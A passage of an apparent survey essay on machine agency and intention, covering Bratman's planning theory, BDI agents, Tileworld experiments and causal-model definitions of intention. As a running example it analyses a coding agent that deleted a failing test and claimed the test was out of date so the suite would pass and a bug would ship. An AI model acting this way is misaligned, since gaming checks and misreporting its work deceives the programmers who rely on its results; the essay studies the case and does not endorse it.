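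Butlin could respond that the standard is too high. If a consideration could move an agent only by way of a further judgement that it is a reason, another judgement would be needed to connect that one to the action, and so on. At some point a person's states must lead her to act without a further judgement. Butterfill can avoid this regress because he does not think of a concern with reasons as an extra goal. He compares it to honesty, which shows in how someone pursues her goals. But it is then unclear what would give a program such a concern. A developer could add a routine that checks whether each choice follows from the robot's records and cancels the ones that don't. That would catch the reversed sign, but Butterfill could ask whether the routine treats anything as a reason.

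People often act without thinking about their reasons either. Davidson discusses a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson holds that the cook need not have reasoned about it, as long as he would have reasoned from his belief and desire to adding the spice if he had been aware of them. By this standard the cook acts for a reason, and the woman running for the bus probably does too, but it isn't clear that the robot does. The cook has a capacity for reasoning that he didn't need to use on this occasion, while the robot has no reasoning beyond its search.

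*Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that Davidson's answer has made it difficult to understand what part the agent's own reasons play in explaining an action. If this is right, a machine could have the pair of states he describes, and they could cause the right output in the right way, without the reasons being the machine's own.

Butlin's conclusion is plausible if "for a reason" means what it means when we say that a hungry rat presses a lever to get pellets. Acting for a reason in this sense is much more than a thermostat can do. It doesn't follow that a system with forward search can treat a consideration as a justification, but Butlin doesn't need that stronger claim, because he words his conclusion cautiously and assumes that agency takes many forms.

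### Intent without a model

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that purposeful behaviour doesn't require planning, and that even a model-free system can have intent. They liken such a system to System 1, the fast, intuitive part of human thinking, though they warn that psychologists dispute the division into two systems. Much of what people do on purpose is fast and habitual, so if habits can be intentional, perhaps a learned policy can be too.

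Ashton and Franklin start from a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Until the kitchen closes, the model-free robot earns points for delivering there, so one might say that it wants to. Training made it more likely to choose corridor A because A led to the kitchen, and this might stand in for the belief. Ashton and Franklin concede that they may be stretching "belief" too far, since the robot can't predict where the corridor will take it.

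They therefore turn to a second test of Duff's, on which an agent intends the effects without which she would consider her action a failure. Many RL systems keep an estimate of expected reward, so one could test for something like disappointment. On the robot's first trip to the closed kitchen, the estimate is 10 and the reward is 0, an error of −10. This error is a reasonable candidate for failure by the system's own standard, and a thermostat has nothing comparable.

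But the test does not tell us what the robot intended. Suppose the kitchen closes and a laundry opens in the same room, where a delivery also earns 10 points. The error is now 0, so the robot is not disappointed, although it has delivered nothing to a kitchen. At most, it intended to earn 10 points. Its value for corridor A contains nothing about kitchens, and we can connect that value to kitchens only by looking at the robot's history. Ashton and Franklin come close to accepting this when they suggest that we may be able to call model-free agents intentional only if we consider them together with their training environment.

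However, using the training environment has drawbacks. The agent in CoinRun got its reward from the coin, so by the first definition it wanted the coin, yet it ran past the coin once the coin had moved. Two robots with the same values for the same two corridors would also have different intentions if corridor A had led to a kitchen in one robot's training and to a laundry in the other's.

The comparison with human habits is weaker than it looks. Ashton and Franklin rely on Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual action can be intentional because a conscious intention starts it, or because the person consciously formed a relevant intention in the past. A commuter who drives to work out of habit decided at some point to take that route, and she could tell a passenger where she is going. The model-free robot never made such a decision. It is more like a rat that has pressed the lever 500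 times, except that the rat once pressed it to get the pellets, and the robot had no such earlier stage.

Ashton and Franklin rightly point out that some laws become unenforceable if nobody will identify intent in an algorithm. Fraud, for example, generally requires an intention to deceive. If intent required a model of the world, a company might try to escape such laws by installing a model-free program. Courts could respond by asking what the program's training rewarded, or what the company hoped to gain by rewarding it. Neither question requires them to decide that the program had a reason of its own.

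## Intentions as plans, in philosophy and in software

Unlike the model-free robot, which never decided on anything, the commuter who drives to work out of habit once decided on her route. Davidson's 1963 theory had no separate place for such a decision. It explained the intention with which someone acts by a belief and a desire, and treated talk of the intention as a way of redescribing the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains why he later changed his mind. Someone may intend to write a book review before she has opened the book. She already has the intention, though there is no action yet to redescribe.

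Most philosophers now accept that intending to do something later is a state of mind. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that this state is not a desire, a belief or a combination of the two. Computer scientists took up his theory almost at once, and it became the basis of belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics and programs.

### What an intention adds to a desire

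Suppose Nora wants to visit her sister in York on Saturday more than she wants to do anything else that day. Her desire leaves open whether she will go. She can keep weighing the visit against a concert until Saturday, and there is nothing wrong with wanting to do both. Once she intends to go, she treats the question as settled and doesn't reopen it without a new reason, such as a rail strike. She starts to work out how to get to York, and turns down an extra Saturday shift without much thought because she can't both work and visit her sister.

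Adding a belief to the desire doesn't have the same effect. Nora might want to go and also predict that she will, because she always gives in when her sister asks. She could predict this while still undecided and keep weighing the concert without inconsistency.

Some philosophers, including David Velleman and Michael Ridge, think that a more elaborate combination of beliefs and desires would be enough to account for intention. It might include a desire not to reopen the question of what to do. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, thinks this dispute has little or no importance for AI, because designers have a good reason to give intentions their own component if intentions do a different job from ordinary desires, whatever intentions are made of. This seems right, but it means that a successful program with a component labelled "intentions" is no evidence against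 Velleman or Ridge.

Other philosophers, following Anscombe, deny that intending is a mental state. On Michael Thompson's view, someone who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already on the way to doing so, even if she has taken no visible step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem of a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. He is no longer on that route, so it is hard to explain what he is aiming at without mentioning his intention. Software designers have followed Bratman in treating intention as a state, since a program that decides now and acts later has to store something in the meantime.

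### Consistency and means-end coherence

Bratman treats intentions as parts of larger plans, and most plans are incomplete. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives the example of someone who decides to buy a book without yet deciding which route to take to the shop or which credit card to use. This is sensible because events are likely to make a detailed plan for the distant future obsolete.

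Two norms apply to plans. Consistency requires, roughly, that a person could carry out all her plans together in a world where her beliefs are true. A plan to spend all her cash on lunch is inconsistent with a plan to pay cash for a book, but it may be consistent with a plan merely to buy the book. Means-end coherence requires her to fill in each plan, in good time, with the steps she believes are necessary to carry it out. Nora can leave her choice of train open on Monday, but her plan to go to York is incoherent if she still hasn't thought about how to get there when the last train is about to leave.

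Desires aren't subject to these norms, and Bratman thinks some of what we do intentionally isn't either. He imagines a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. The games are linked so that he can hit either target but not both, and he knows this. He reasonably tries for each, and hits the first. He hit it intentionally, but if he intended to hit it, he presumably intended to hit the other too, and those intentions together would be inconsistent with his belief that he can't hit both. Bratman concludes that someone can do something intentionally without having intended to do exactly that.

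### The 1988 architecture

Bratman's theory suits computing because it explains why an agent with limited time and computing power needs intentions. An agent that could instantly work out the best action at every moment would have little use for them, but real agents take time to think, and the world may change while they do. Bratman and colleagues therefore proposed an architecture in which plans reduce how much the agent has to think.

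The architecture stores beliefs, desires, adopted plans, and a library of recipes for achieving various ends. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in incomplete plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes further options when the environment changes. A compatibility filter then blocks any option that conflicts with existing plans. The agent deliberates about the remaining options and adds those it chooses to its plans.

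A filter alone would make the agent too rigid, so a filter override runs alongside it. The override lists conditions under which the agent should consider an option that conflicts with its plans. If an option meets one of these conditions, the agent weighs it against the existing plan and may still keep the plan. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders in this way and bold when it doesn't.

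They illustrate the difference with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a faulty display, plans to replace the picture tube, and brings a new one. Its next step depends on what it finds.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast control is off | Reconsiders and turns up the contrast | Caution pays, since this is much cheaper |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders at length and repairs it | Caution doesn't pay, since repair is only slightly better |
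| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | Caution doesn't pay |
| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | Carries on with its plan | Boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Carries on with its plan | Boldness doesn't pay |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing would displace important work | Carries on with its plan | Boldness pays |

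In the last case Rosie installs the worse tube, but this isn't a design flaw, because the time saved was worth more than the difference between the tubes. Designers can't avoid every bad outcome in the table, since a more sensitive override makes Rosie waste more time on reconsideration and a less sensitive one makes Rosie miss more good opportunities.

An override that made no mistakes would also defeat its own purpose. If it let an option through only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could adopt every such option without deliberating. So the override has to use little computation and predict only imperfectly what the agent would conclude by deliberating.

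### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested this architecture in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes appear as it works. Cariani describes one of their rules for deliberation, which gives each hole $h$ a likely value:

$$LV(h) = \frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

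The numerator is the number of points for filling the hole. The denominator is the agent's distance from the hole plus, for each of the $n$ tiles needed to fill it, twice the tile's distance from the hole. The override compares only the points, and triggers when the new hole's points exceed the current hole's by more than a set margin $v$.

The two rules can give different results. Suppose the agent is heading for a 12-point hole 4 squares away, which needs one tile, 4 squares from the hole. Its likely value is 12 / (4 + 8) = 1. A 20-point hole appears 10 squares away, and its nearest tile is 15 squares from it, so its likely value is 20 / (10 + 30) = 0.5. If $v$ is 5, the 8-point difference triggers the override, but the agent deliberates and keeps the original hole as its goal. It loses a little time deliberating, as Rosie did with the failing tube.

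Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a variant of Tileworld to compare agents that reconsider at fixed intervals. The cautious agent deliberated again at every clock tick, an intermediate agent every $k$ ticks, and the bold agent only after completing its current intention. According to Cariani, the bold agent did best when the world changed slowly, and the cautious agent when it changed very fast.

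Suppose each round of deliberation and each step takes one tick, and a hole is 10 steps away. The bold agent deliberates once and arrives after 11 ticks, while the cautious agent deliberates before every step and needs 20. If holes last for hundreds of ticks, the bold agent can fill nearly twice as many. But if the hole disappears after 4 ticks, the cautious agent turns round while the bold agent keeps walking to an empty square.

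These results support Bratman's claim that stability is useful, within limits, but show that no level of stability is best in every environment. They don't test his theory of the human mind. They also don't directly test the 1988 override, because the agents reconsidered based on elapsed time. Cariani objects that the mere passage of time is a poor reason to reconsider. An agent going after a valuable hole should ignore a low-value one, however long it has been since the agent last deliberated.

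Later researchers treated whether to deliberate as a separate decision. In one model by Schut and colleagues, the agent divides the average distance to a square on the board by the estimated number of new holes, and reconsiders if its intended hole is more steps away than the result. If the hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 12, the agent reconsiders when there are four new holes, because 6 is more than 3, but carries on when there is only one. Cariani finds these quantities somewhat arbitrary, since they ignore how many points the holes are worth. He would have an agent reconsider whenever an option incompatible with its current intention is good enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort.

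### A goal that persists

While these researchers built and tested agents, others tried to define intention in logic. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, a paper of 1990, aimed both to specify artificial agents and to approximate a theory of human action. Their central idea is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition, which in slightly different notation is:

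$$\begin{aligned}\text{P-GOAL}(x,p) \equiv\ & \text{GOAL}(x, \text{LATER}\ p) \ \land\ \text{BEL}(x, \lnot p)\ \land \\ & \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p) \lor \text{BEL}(x,\Box\lnot p),\ \lnot\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\ p)\big)\end{aligned}$$

In words, agent $x$ has a persistent goal that $p$ if it has the goal that $p$ will be true later, believes that $p$ is false now, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ will never be true. The box $\Box$ means "always".

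An intention to perform an action $a$ is then a persistent goal of a particular kind:

$$\text{INTEND}(x,a) \equiv \text{P-GOAL}\big(x, \text{DONE}(x, \text{BEL}(x, \text{HAPPENS}\ a)?;\ a)\big)$$

The question mark stands for a test, and the semicolon means "followed by". So the agent is committed to having done $a$ immediately after believing that it was about to do $a$. An agent that intends to delete a file and then deletes it by accident has not carried out its intention.

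Bratman held that an intention is a separate state that doesn't reduce to beliefs and desires, but this definition builds intentions out of a pattern of beliefs and goals over time. Munindar Singh identified some odd consequences of the definition in 1992. An agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because to have a persistent goal it must believe that the goal is not yet true. A lumberjack who has just swung his axe believes that he has just swung it, so he can't have that as a persistent goal, and therefore can't intend to swing again. Creel and colleagues solve this by requiring every intended action to have an expected outcome, such as a deeper cut with each swing.

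This repair works for many tasks but is too strict as an account of people, who sometimes do things intentionally for no further purpose. Singh also found that the original axioms allow a goal to come true without the agent acting. They imply that an improbable goal will come about if the agent persists with it, is never wrong in believing it has succeeded, and never comes to think the goal impossible. Creel and colleagues add an assumption that agents don't put off acting forever.

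The logic also cannot explain what makes an event an agent's own action, a question that mattered to Davidson, because its models simply specify which agent performs each event. The definition of intention requires a certain belief to come just before the action but doesn't require the belief to cause it, so it does not exclude deviant causation.

### Rao and Georgeff's alternative

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, sided with Bratman and made intention a basic attitude alongside belief and goal. Their logic represents each way the world might be as a tree, with a single past and a branching future. If Nora doesn't know whether trains are running on Saturday, at least two trees are compatible with her beliefs. The branches within each tree are the courses of action open to her. Her goals select some of these branches, and her intentions narrow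 that selection further.

An agent in this logic always attempts a simple action that it intends to do now, though the environment determines whether it succeeds. For intentions about the future, Rao and Georgeff define three policies. An agent with blind commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. An agent with single-minded commitment also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible. An agent with open-minded commitment keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal. In symbols, single-minded commitment is:

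$$\text{INTEND}(A\Diamond p) \rightarrow A\big(\text{INTEND}(A\Diamond p)\ U\ (\text{BEL}(p) \lor \lnot\text{BEL}(E\Diamond p))\big)$$

Here $A$ means "on every branch", $E$ means "on some branch", $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $U$ means "until". Suppose a robot intends to deliver a parcel to an office, and the office burns down. With blind commitment, the robot keeps trying to deliver the parcel. With single-minded commitment, it stops once it learns of the fire. If the robot instead loses the goal because the sender cancels the delivery, open-minded commitment lets it stop even though delivery is still possible. Designers can also mix these policies, for instance by making an agent open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen.

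Rao and Georgeff prove that an agent with blind commitment will eventually believe it has succeeded, assuming also that no intention lasts forever. They note that this result has limited use because it holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. Singh makes a similar complaint about Cohen and Levesque. To get a more useful theorem, Rao and Georgeff assume that the agent does only what it intends and doesn't forget what it believed along the way.

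A logic of this kind describes an agent but isn't a program. A BDI program runs an interpreter, which repeats a cycle of steps. The following simplified version combines the 1988 architecture with single-minded commitment:

```
repeat:
    observe the environment and update beliefs
    drop intentions believed to be achieved
    drop intentions no longer believed possible
    list ways to fill in partial plans, and new opportunities
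    remove options that conflict with existing intentions,
        unless they trigger the override
    choose among the remaining options and update intentions
    carry out the next step of a current intention
```

The BDI model was possibly the best-known model of agents that reason about what to do by the time Georgeff, Pell and colleagues reviewed it, but programmers often simplified it. Cariani notes that Wooldridge's textbook account of BDI agents deliberately leaves out the filter override.

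### The dental patient

A woman intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain. Any theory of intention should account for this difference. A logic can easily fail to do so by implying that agents intend everything they believe will follow from what they intend, which would mean that the woman intends the pain.

Bratman's account of what intentions do gives a natural explanation. If the patient intended the pain, she would look for ways to make sure it happened and rule out options that prevented it. But she only looks for ways to get the filling, and accepting an injection that stops the pain wouldn't frustrate any of her plans.

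Cohen and Levesque's logic separates what an agent intends from the side effects she expects by which goals she would keep if her beliefs changed. Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled. As long as she is sure that the filling will hurt, pain occurs in every future compatible with her goals. But she has no persistent goal of being in pain, because if she came to think that the filling might be painless, she could drop the pain as a goal and keep the filling. Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if her belief does change at some point. If she always believes that fillings hurt, then under this logic she is committed to the pain as well as the filling.

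Their own solution requires every tree that fits her beliefs to have a corresponding tree that fits her goals, but it allows additional goal trees that don't fit her beliefs. In one of these, the dentist fills the tooth and it doesn't hurt. Since pain doesn't occur in all her goal trees, pain is not her goal, and the same construction applies to her intentions. She can still use her belief that it will hurt, for example in deciding to bring a painkiller.

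This solution allows too much. The patient also believes that she will get the filling only if she goes to the dentist, so by the same construction she can intend to have the filling without intending to go. This violates means-end coherence, one of Bratman's two norms. The logic doesn't distinguish a necessary means from an unwanted side effect, because it represents both as things that she believes always accompany the filling. A better criterion would have to account for how each contributes to the result, as causal tests for separating means from side effects are meant to do.

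Doing something intentionally is also different from intending to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose job is to pump water into a house, and who keeps pumping after he discovers that the water is poisoned. He neither wants nor intends to harm the people inside. But he poisons them intentionally, so an outcome can be intentional even if it was only a side effect.

### Why plans ought to be coherent

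BDI programs implement much of Bratman's theory. They act on partial plans, fill them in as needed, and don't keep reconsidering them. The BDI logics capture less of the theory. Rao and Georgeff's agent believes every logical truth and all the logical consequences of its beliefs, so it never runs out of time to think. In Bratman's theory, limited time to think is the main reason for having intentions. The agent also intends every logical truth, including that one plus one is two, which no one can plan to bring about.

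The norm of consistency also changed when plans moved into software. Nora's plans ought to be consistent, but they might not be, and she would then be open to criticism. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, consistency is an axiom, so the logic has no models of an agent with inconsistent intentions and can't describe such an agent as irrational. An agent in the 1988 architecture can fall short of consistency, because Bratman and colleagues allow for a "leaky" filter that lets incompatible options through. But such a leak is a fault in a component, judged by the designer's standard.

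This leaves open why an agent ought to be coherent at all. Software agents ought to be coherent because coherent agents generally perform better by the designer's measure. Bratman gives a similar answer for one part of human rationality. In a passage that Cariani quotes, he says it is rational to stick to an intention without thinking if this comes from general habits that are reasonable to have, which we can judge broadly by their consequences.

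But a good general habit can have bad results in a particular case. Suppose Nora also agrees to work on Saturday, on the off chance that her sister will cancel, and her sister does cancel. Nora's inconsistent plans did no harm, and she even earned some money. Something still seems wrong with those plans, and the general benefits of consistency don't easily explain what.

Some philosophers explain why intentions should be consistent by arguing that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, so inconsistent intentions produce inconsistent beliefs. This explanation doesn't work in Rao and Georgeff's logic, where an agent that intends to do something need only believe that it is possible. Bratman later connected coherence to a person's capacity to govern her own life. A designer doesn't have to choose between these explanations, because the program will run the same way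 whichever is right. But the choice matters if we want to know whether an incoherent program has made a mistake by its own standards or has only failed to do what its owner wanted.

### Planning by simulation

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, draws on reinforcement learning to define planning as the simulation of future decisions using a model of the environment. It argues that this account undermines two of Bratman's claims, that forming an intention ends deliberation and that it shifts our reasoning from ends to means. An agent that simulates outcomes has to consider the steps leading to them, so it selects ends and means together.

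The abstract supports this with experiments in which people's first choice affects which options they get next. That choice reflects both how likely they are to reach each later option and how valuable it is, which suggests that they simulate the sequence. This is a fair point against a strict division between choosing an end and choosing the means, since Nora may well check the ticket price before she decides to go to York.

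But the experiments mostly concern how people reach a decision, and Bratman's main claim is about what happens afterwards. An agent that runs a new simulation before every step is an extreme case of Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent, with the same loss of time. If it saves time by storing the result and acting on it for a while, the stored result begins to function as an intention. According to the abstract, an agent can also group many small movements into a single option to simulate. This reduces the number of choices the agent has to consider, much as plans do.

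### Whether an LLM agent keeps to its plan

LLM agents raise these questions again, because they work for long periods and usually write down what they are going to do. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, credits the BDI tradition with showing that an agent needs lasting commitments, but argues that having an intention doesn't determine when to act on it, which he calls the activation problem. He imagines a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from its user's workplace, several messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The assistant has to decide which of these to mention and when, and whether to say nothing for now.

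The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Its criticism applies well to the logics, which include little about timing. The 1988 architecture can accommodate the problem, since the opportunity analyser would detect the three signals and the override would determine which justified an interruption. However, Bratman and colleagues left designers to specify those components, and an assistant that deals with a person's whole life needs a much longer list of conditions than Rosie does.

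Ferreira also observes that a language model can reason fluently without maintaining lasting commitments. A to-do list that an agent writes at the start of a task functions as a plan in Bratman's sense only if it leads the agent to work out the steps for each item, keeps the agent from taking up incompatible options, and survives minor distractions. Researchers could test whether the list guides the agent by changing it halfway through the task. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, the list was not guiding it.

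They could also borrow the design of the Tileworld experiments. Some runs would offer the agent a tempting but irrelevant task, such as tidying an unrelated file, and others would give it information that makes its plan pointless. An agent that often takes up the irrelevant task is too cautious, in the 1988 sense of reconsidering too readily. One that carries on with the pointless plan is too bold, though it would get a perfect score on a test of persistence alone.

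Unlike Rosie, the agent may also lose its plan if a long task forces the surrounding program to shorten the accumulated text and the summary leaves the plan out. The agent would then abandon the plan without having reconsidered it, much as a person might forget an appointment. Developers could prevent this by storing the plan in a separate file and adding it to the text before every step, which is roughly what a BDI program does with its intentions.

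The coding agent that deleted the failing test seems at first to have abandoned a plan. It tried twice to repair the date-handling code, which suggests a goal of repairing it, and then stopped. If this was a persistent goal by Cohen and Levesque's definition, the agent should have dropped it only on believing that the code was repaired or never would be. Instead, it wrote that the test was out of date.

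Cohen and Levesque also allow for a weaker commitment, which an agent keeps only as long as it believes certain background conditions hold. If the agent meant to repair the code only because the test showed a fault, it could properly give up the repair after deciding that the test was out of date. But this explains what happened only if the judgement about the test influenced the agent's decision to drop the repair. If the agent dropped it for some other reason, or for none, the sentence it wrote about the test is no evidence that it reconsidered its plan.

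## Defining intention with causal models

The BDI logics had trouble separating what an agent intends from what it merely expects, as the case of the dental patient showed. Another approach is to ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. If the patient's tooth were going to be filled whether or not she saw the dentist, she would have no reason to go, so she intends the filling. If she were going to be in pain either way, she would still go, so she doesn't intend the pain.

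Two groups of computer scientists have used causal models to turn this idea into formal definitions. These models can represent what would happen if someone secured one outcome and changed nothing else.

### Causal models and influence diagrams

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. The values of exogenous variables are set outside the model. Every other variable is endogenous, and an equation determines its value from the values of other variables.

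Take the coding agent and its failing test. Suppose the agent can't repair the date-handling code, and the programmer will release the software if and only if the suite passes. Let $A$ be 1 if the agent deletes the test, and 0 if it leaves the test in place and reports the failure. Let $P$ be 1 if the suite passes, and $B$ be 1 if the bug ships. The equations are:

$$P = A, \qquad B = P$$

In each equation, the variables on the right cause the variable on the left. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. If the test runner breaks and always reports a pass, this intervention sets $P$ to 1. The deletion then has no effect on $P$, but $P$ still causes $B$, so the bug ships. If a colleague releases the software without waiting for the tests, that intervention sets $B$ to 1 and has no effect on $P$.

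An influence diagram adds an agent to such a model. It has decision variables, which the agent sets by following a policy, and numerical utility variables, whose expected total the agent tries to maximise. The remaining endogenous variables are chance variables. Arrows show which variables depend on which, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The diagram can represent the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. Definitions of intention usually need the version based on the agent's beliefs, since an agent can't intend a result it doesn't foresee.

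Suppose the coding agent gains 10 units of utility if the suite passes, loses 2 if the bug ships, and loses 1 for deleting a file. Deleting the test is worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 and leaving it is worth 0. We can guarantee each outcome in advance and check whether leaving the test becomes at least as good as deleting it was.

| Outcome secured in advance | Utility of leaving the test | At least 7? |
|---|---|---|
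| None | 0 | No |
| The suite passes | 10 − 2 = 8 | Yes |
| The bug ships | −2 | No |
| Both | 10 − 2 = 8 | Yes |

If the test suite were sure to pass anyway, deleting the test would be pointless, so the agent intends the suite to pass. The agent would still have a reason to delete the test if the bug were sure to ship, so shipping the bug is a side effect.

### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

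Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, first define which variables an agent intends to affect. Because the agent may be unsure how the world works, they give it an epistemic state $\mathcal{E} = (\Pr, \mathcal{K}, \mathbf{u})$. Here $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of causal settings the agent considers possible, where a causal setting $(M, \vec{u})$ is a causal model together with values for its exogenous variables. The function $\Pr$ gives the probabilities of these settings, and $\mathbf{u}$ is the agent's utility function.

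An agent intends to affect the variables $\vec{O}$ by doing $a$, given $\mathcal{E}$ and a reference set $REF(a)$ of alternative actions, if and only if some set $\vec{O}'$ that includes $\vec{O}$ meets two conditions. Let $EU$ be the agent's expected utility after the interventions in brackets, which is the average of $\mathbf{u}$ over the settings in $\mathcal{K}$, weighted by $\Pr$. The first condition is then:

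$$EU(A\leftarrow a) \;\le\; \max_{a'\in REF(a)} EU(A\leftarrow a',\ \vec{O}'\leftarrow \vec{o}'_a)$$

Here $\vec{o}'_a$ stands for the values that the variables in $\vec{O}'$ would take under $a$. The left-hand side is the expected utility of $a$. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the best alternative, if the variables in $\vec{O}'$ keep those values.

The second condition is that $\vec{O}'$ is minimal. For every strict subset $\vec{O}^*$ of $\vec{O}'$, the left-hand side must be greater than the right-hand side when $\vec{O}^*$ replaces $\vec{O}'$. This is why the last row of the table does not make shipping the bug intended. Securing both outcomes removes the agent's reason to delete the test, but securing the pass alone is enough to do that.

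The definition mentions a larger set because people can act for several reasons at once. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella. He values each death at 50 and going to jail at −200. If the chance of jail is one in ten, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If one death were guaranteed without the bomb, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so he would still plant it. He would lose his reason to plant it only if both deaths were guaranteed, which would make doing nothing worth 100. He therefore intends to affect both.

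What an agent counts as intending also depends on the reference set, the alternative actions with which the chosen action is compared. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends to affect both his earnings and her opinion of him, but if it is another job at the same pay, he intends to affect only her opinion. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the default action, or what others would regard as the moral choice, as the alternative, but they accept that people may disagree about the right comparison.

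So far the definition covers variables and not particular outcomes. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. An agent therefore intends to bring about $\vec{O} = \vec{o}$ by doing $a$ if and only if it intends to affect $\vec{O}$, it considers $\vec{o}$ a possible result of $a$, and for every other possible result $\vec{o}^*$ of $a$:

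$$EU(\vec{O}\leftarrow\vec{o}) \;\ge\; EU(\vec{O}\leftarrow\vec{o}^*)$$

Under this definition, the intended outcome is the best one the agent thinks the action could have. The agent may also foresee outcomes it doesn't intend. Lawyers sometimes treat an almost certain side effect as "obliquely" intended, and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) broadens the definition to cover such cases, which could include the shipped bug.

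### What Ward and colleagues change

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep most of the first of these definitions but replace the second. They object that an agent may have no influence over the best possible outcome. In their example, a recommendation algorithm gains utility when a user watches what it recommends, but gains most when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running. The second definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only by falling asleep, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations bring about.

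Their solution is to ask which outcomes the agent intends in which circumstances. A setting $\mathbf{e}$ assigns a value to every exogenous variable. An agent with policy $\pi$ intentionally causes the outcomes of $\mathbf{O}$ in $\mathbf{e}$ if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set $\mathbf{Y} \supseteq \mathbf{O}$ and, for each $Y$ in $\mathbf{Y}$, a set of settings $\mathbf{w}^Y$, such that $\mathbf{e}$ is in $\mathbf{w}^O$ for every $O$ in $\mathbf{O}$.
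2. Some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ in the reference set $REF(\pi)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U\in\mathbf{U}} U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{U\in\mathbf{U}} U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}\Big]$$

3. No proper subset of $\mathbf{Y}$ or of any $\mathbf{w}^Y$ satisfies this inequality.

$\mathbf{U}$ is the set of utility variables, and $\mathbf{W}$ collects the sets $\mathbf{w}^Y$. The subscript on the right means that each variable $Y$ in $\mathbf{Y}$ takes the value it would have under $\pi$ in the settings in $\mathbf{w}^Y$, and behaves normally in all other settings.

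Suppose a faulty clock on the test machine occasionally makes the date test pass, and the coding agent deletes the test without running it again. On most days the agent intentionally causes the suite to pass, but not on a day when the clock is wrong, because the suite would have passed anyway. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

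They also move from single actions to policies, which makes the definition easier to apply to RL. Their proofs cover only models with one decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. They leave models with several decisions to later work.

### Reading intentions off behaviour

Researchers seldom know the utilities or beliefs of a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, which treats the system as a function $\Gamma$ from causal models to policies. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the model of the actual environment and $\pi = \Gamma(\mathcal{M})$. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to a minimal set, in the same sense as before, for which

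$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}})$$

That is, the system changes its policy when we guarantee those outcomes. The behavioural and subjective definitions agree if the system chooses an optimal policy under every intervention and follows $\pi$ instead of an alternative only when $\pi$ earns strictly more utility. Otherwise they can disagree. Under the behavioural definition, even a thermostat intends a warm room, because it leaves the heater off if we hold the room at 20 degrees by other means. Ward and colleagues concede that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it suits a system better the more closely that system resembles a rational agent.

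Ward and colleagues' first test case reuses results from CoinRun, the platform game in which agents learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. When researchers put the coin in front of such an agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end of the level, so it did intend to get the coin. This reading is reasonable, but they did not check every set of outcomes that might include the coin, because there are too many.

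To test for intention in language models, they gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, a prompt, then edited the prompt so that a particular outcome was already guaranteed, and checked whether the reply changed meaningfully. In one example, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, this change means that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help.

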